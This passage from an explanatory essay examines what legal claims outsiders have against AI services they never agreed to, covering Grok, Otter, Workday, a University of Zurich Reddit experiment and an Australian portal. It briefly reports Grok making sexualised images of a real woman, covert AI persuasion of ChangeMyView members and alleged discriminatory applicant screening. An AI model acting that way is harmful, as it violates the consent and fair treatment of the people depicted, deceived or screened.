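| Grok | Regulators and the person depicted | Slow investigations; the EU ban covers only intimate or explicit images |
| Otter | The person recorded | Knowing about the recording and, for some claims, describing the conversation |
| University of Zurich | The university and Reddit | Members had no obvious legal claim |
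| Workday | Rejected applicants | Proving a pattern across many applications |
| Australian portal | Mainly the government | Proving intent; people named in files may not know |

The strongest laws give outsiders a right that only they can waive. The EU's ban depends on whether the woman in the picture agreed, and the Illinois law depends on whether the person whose voice Otter recorded did. Workday's applicants are protected differently, because an employer can't make age discrimination lawful by having them accept it in an application's terms. The members of ChangeMyView had neither protection, so they depended on the university to discipline its own staff.

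People who have accepted a service's terms can be worse off than people who never did. A federal judge in California dismissed a claim about Facebook users' voiceprints because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. Someone whom Otter records on a colleague's call has given no such permission. When the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexualised images Grok had made of her, xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms required her to bring her case there. Those terms could affect where she could sue, but they did not show that she had agreed to the images.

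Companies also rely on their users to confirm that outsiders have consented. Otter's customers are supposed to obtain their guests' consent, and Grok's users guarantee that they have permission to upload someone's face or voice. The Zurich researchers showed how easily such an assurance can be false. A company could easily check some of these assurances, for example by having a meeting assistant request consent from everyone on the call before it starts recording. Checking whether a stranger in a photograph had agreed to an edit would be much harder, which is a good reason to refuse the most harmful edits by default.

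Even a successful claim would give outsiders little influence over a model's other values. If Mobley wins, Workday may have to pay damages or change its software, but applicants will not get to decide how much weight it gives to a degree or a previous job. Carla could have a similar claim if the letting agent's chatbot marked her down for an employment gap caused by illness or caring for a child, because the rule might put disabled people or women at an unlawful disadvantage. If she had spent the year travelling, she would probably have no claim, even if she thought the answer was unfair.
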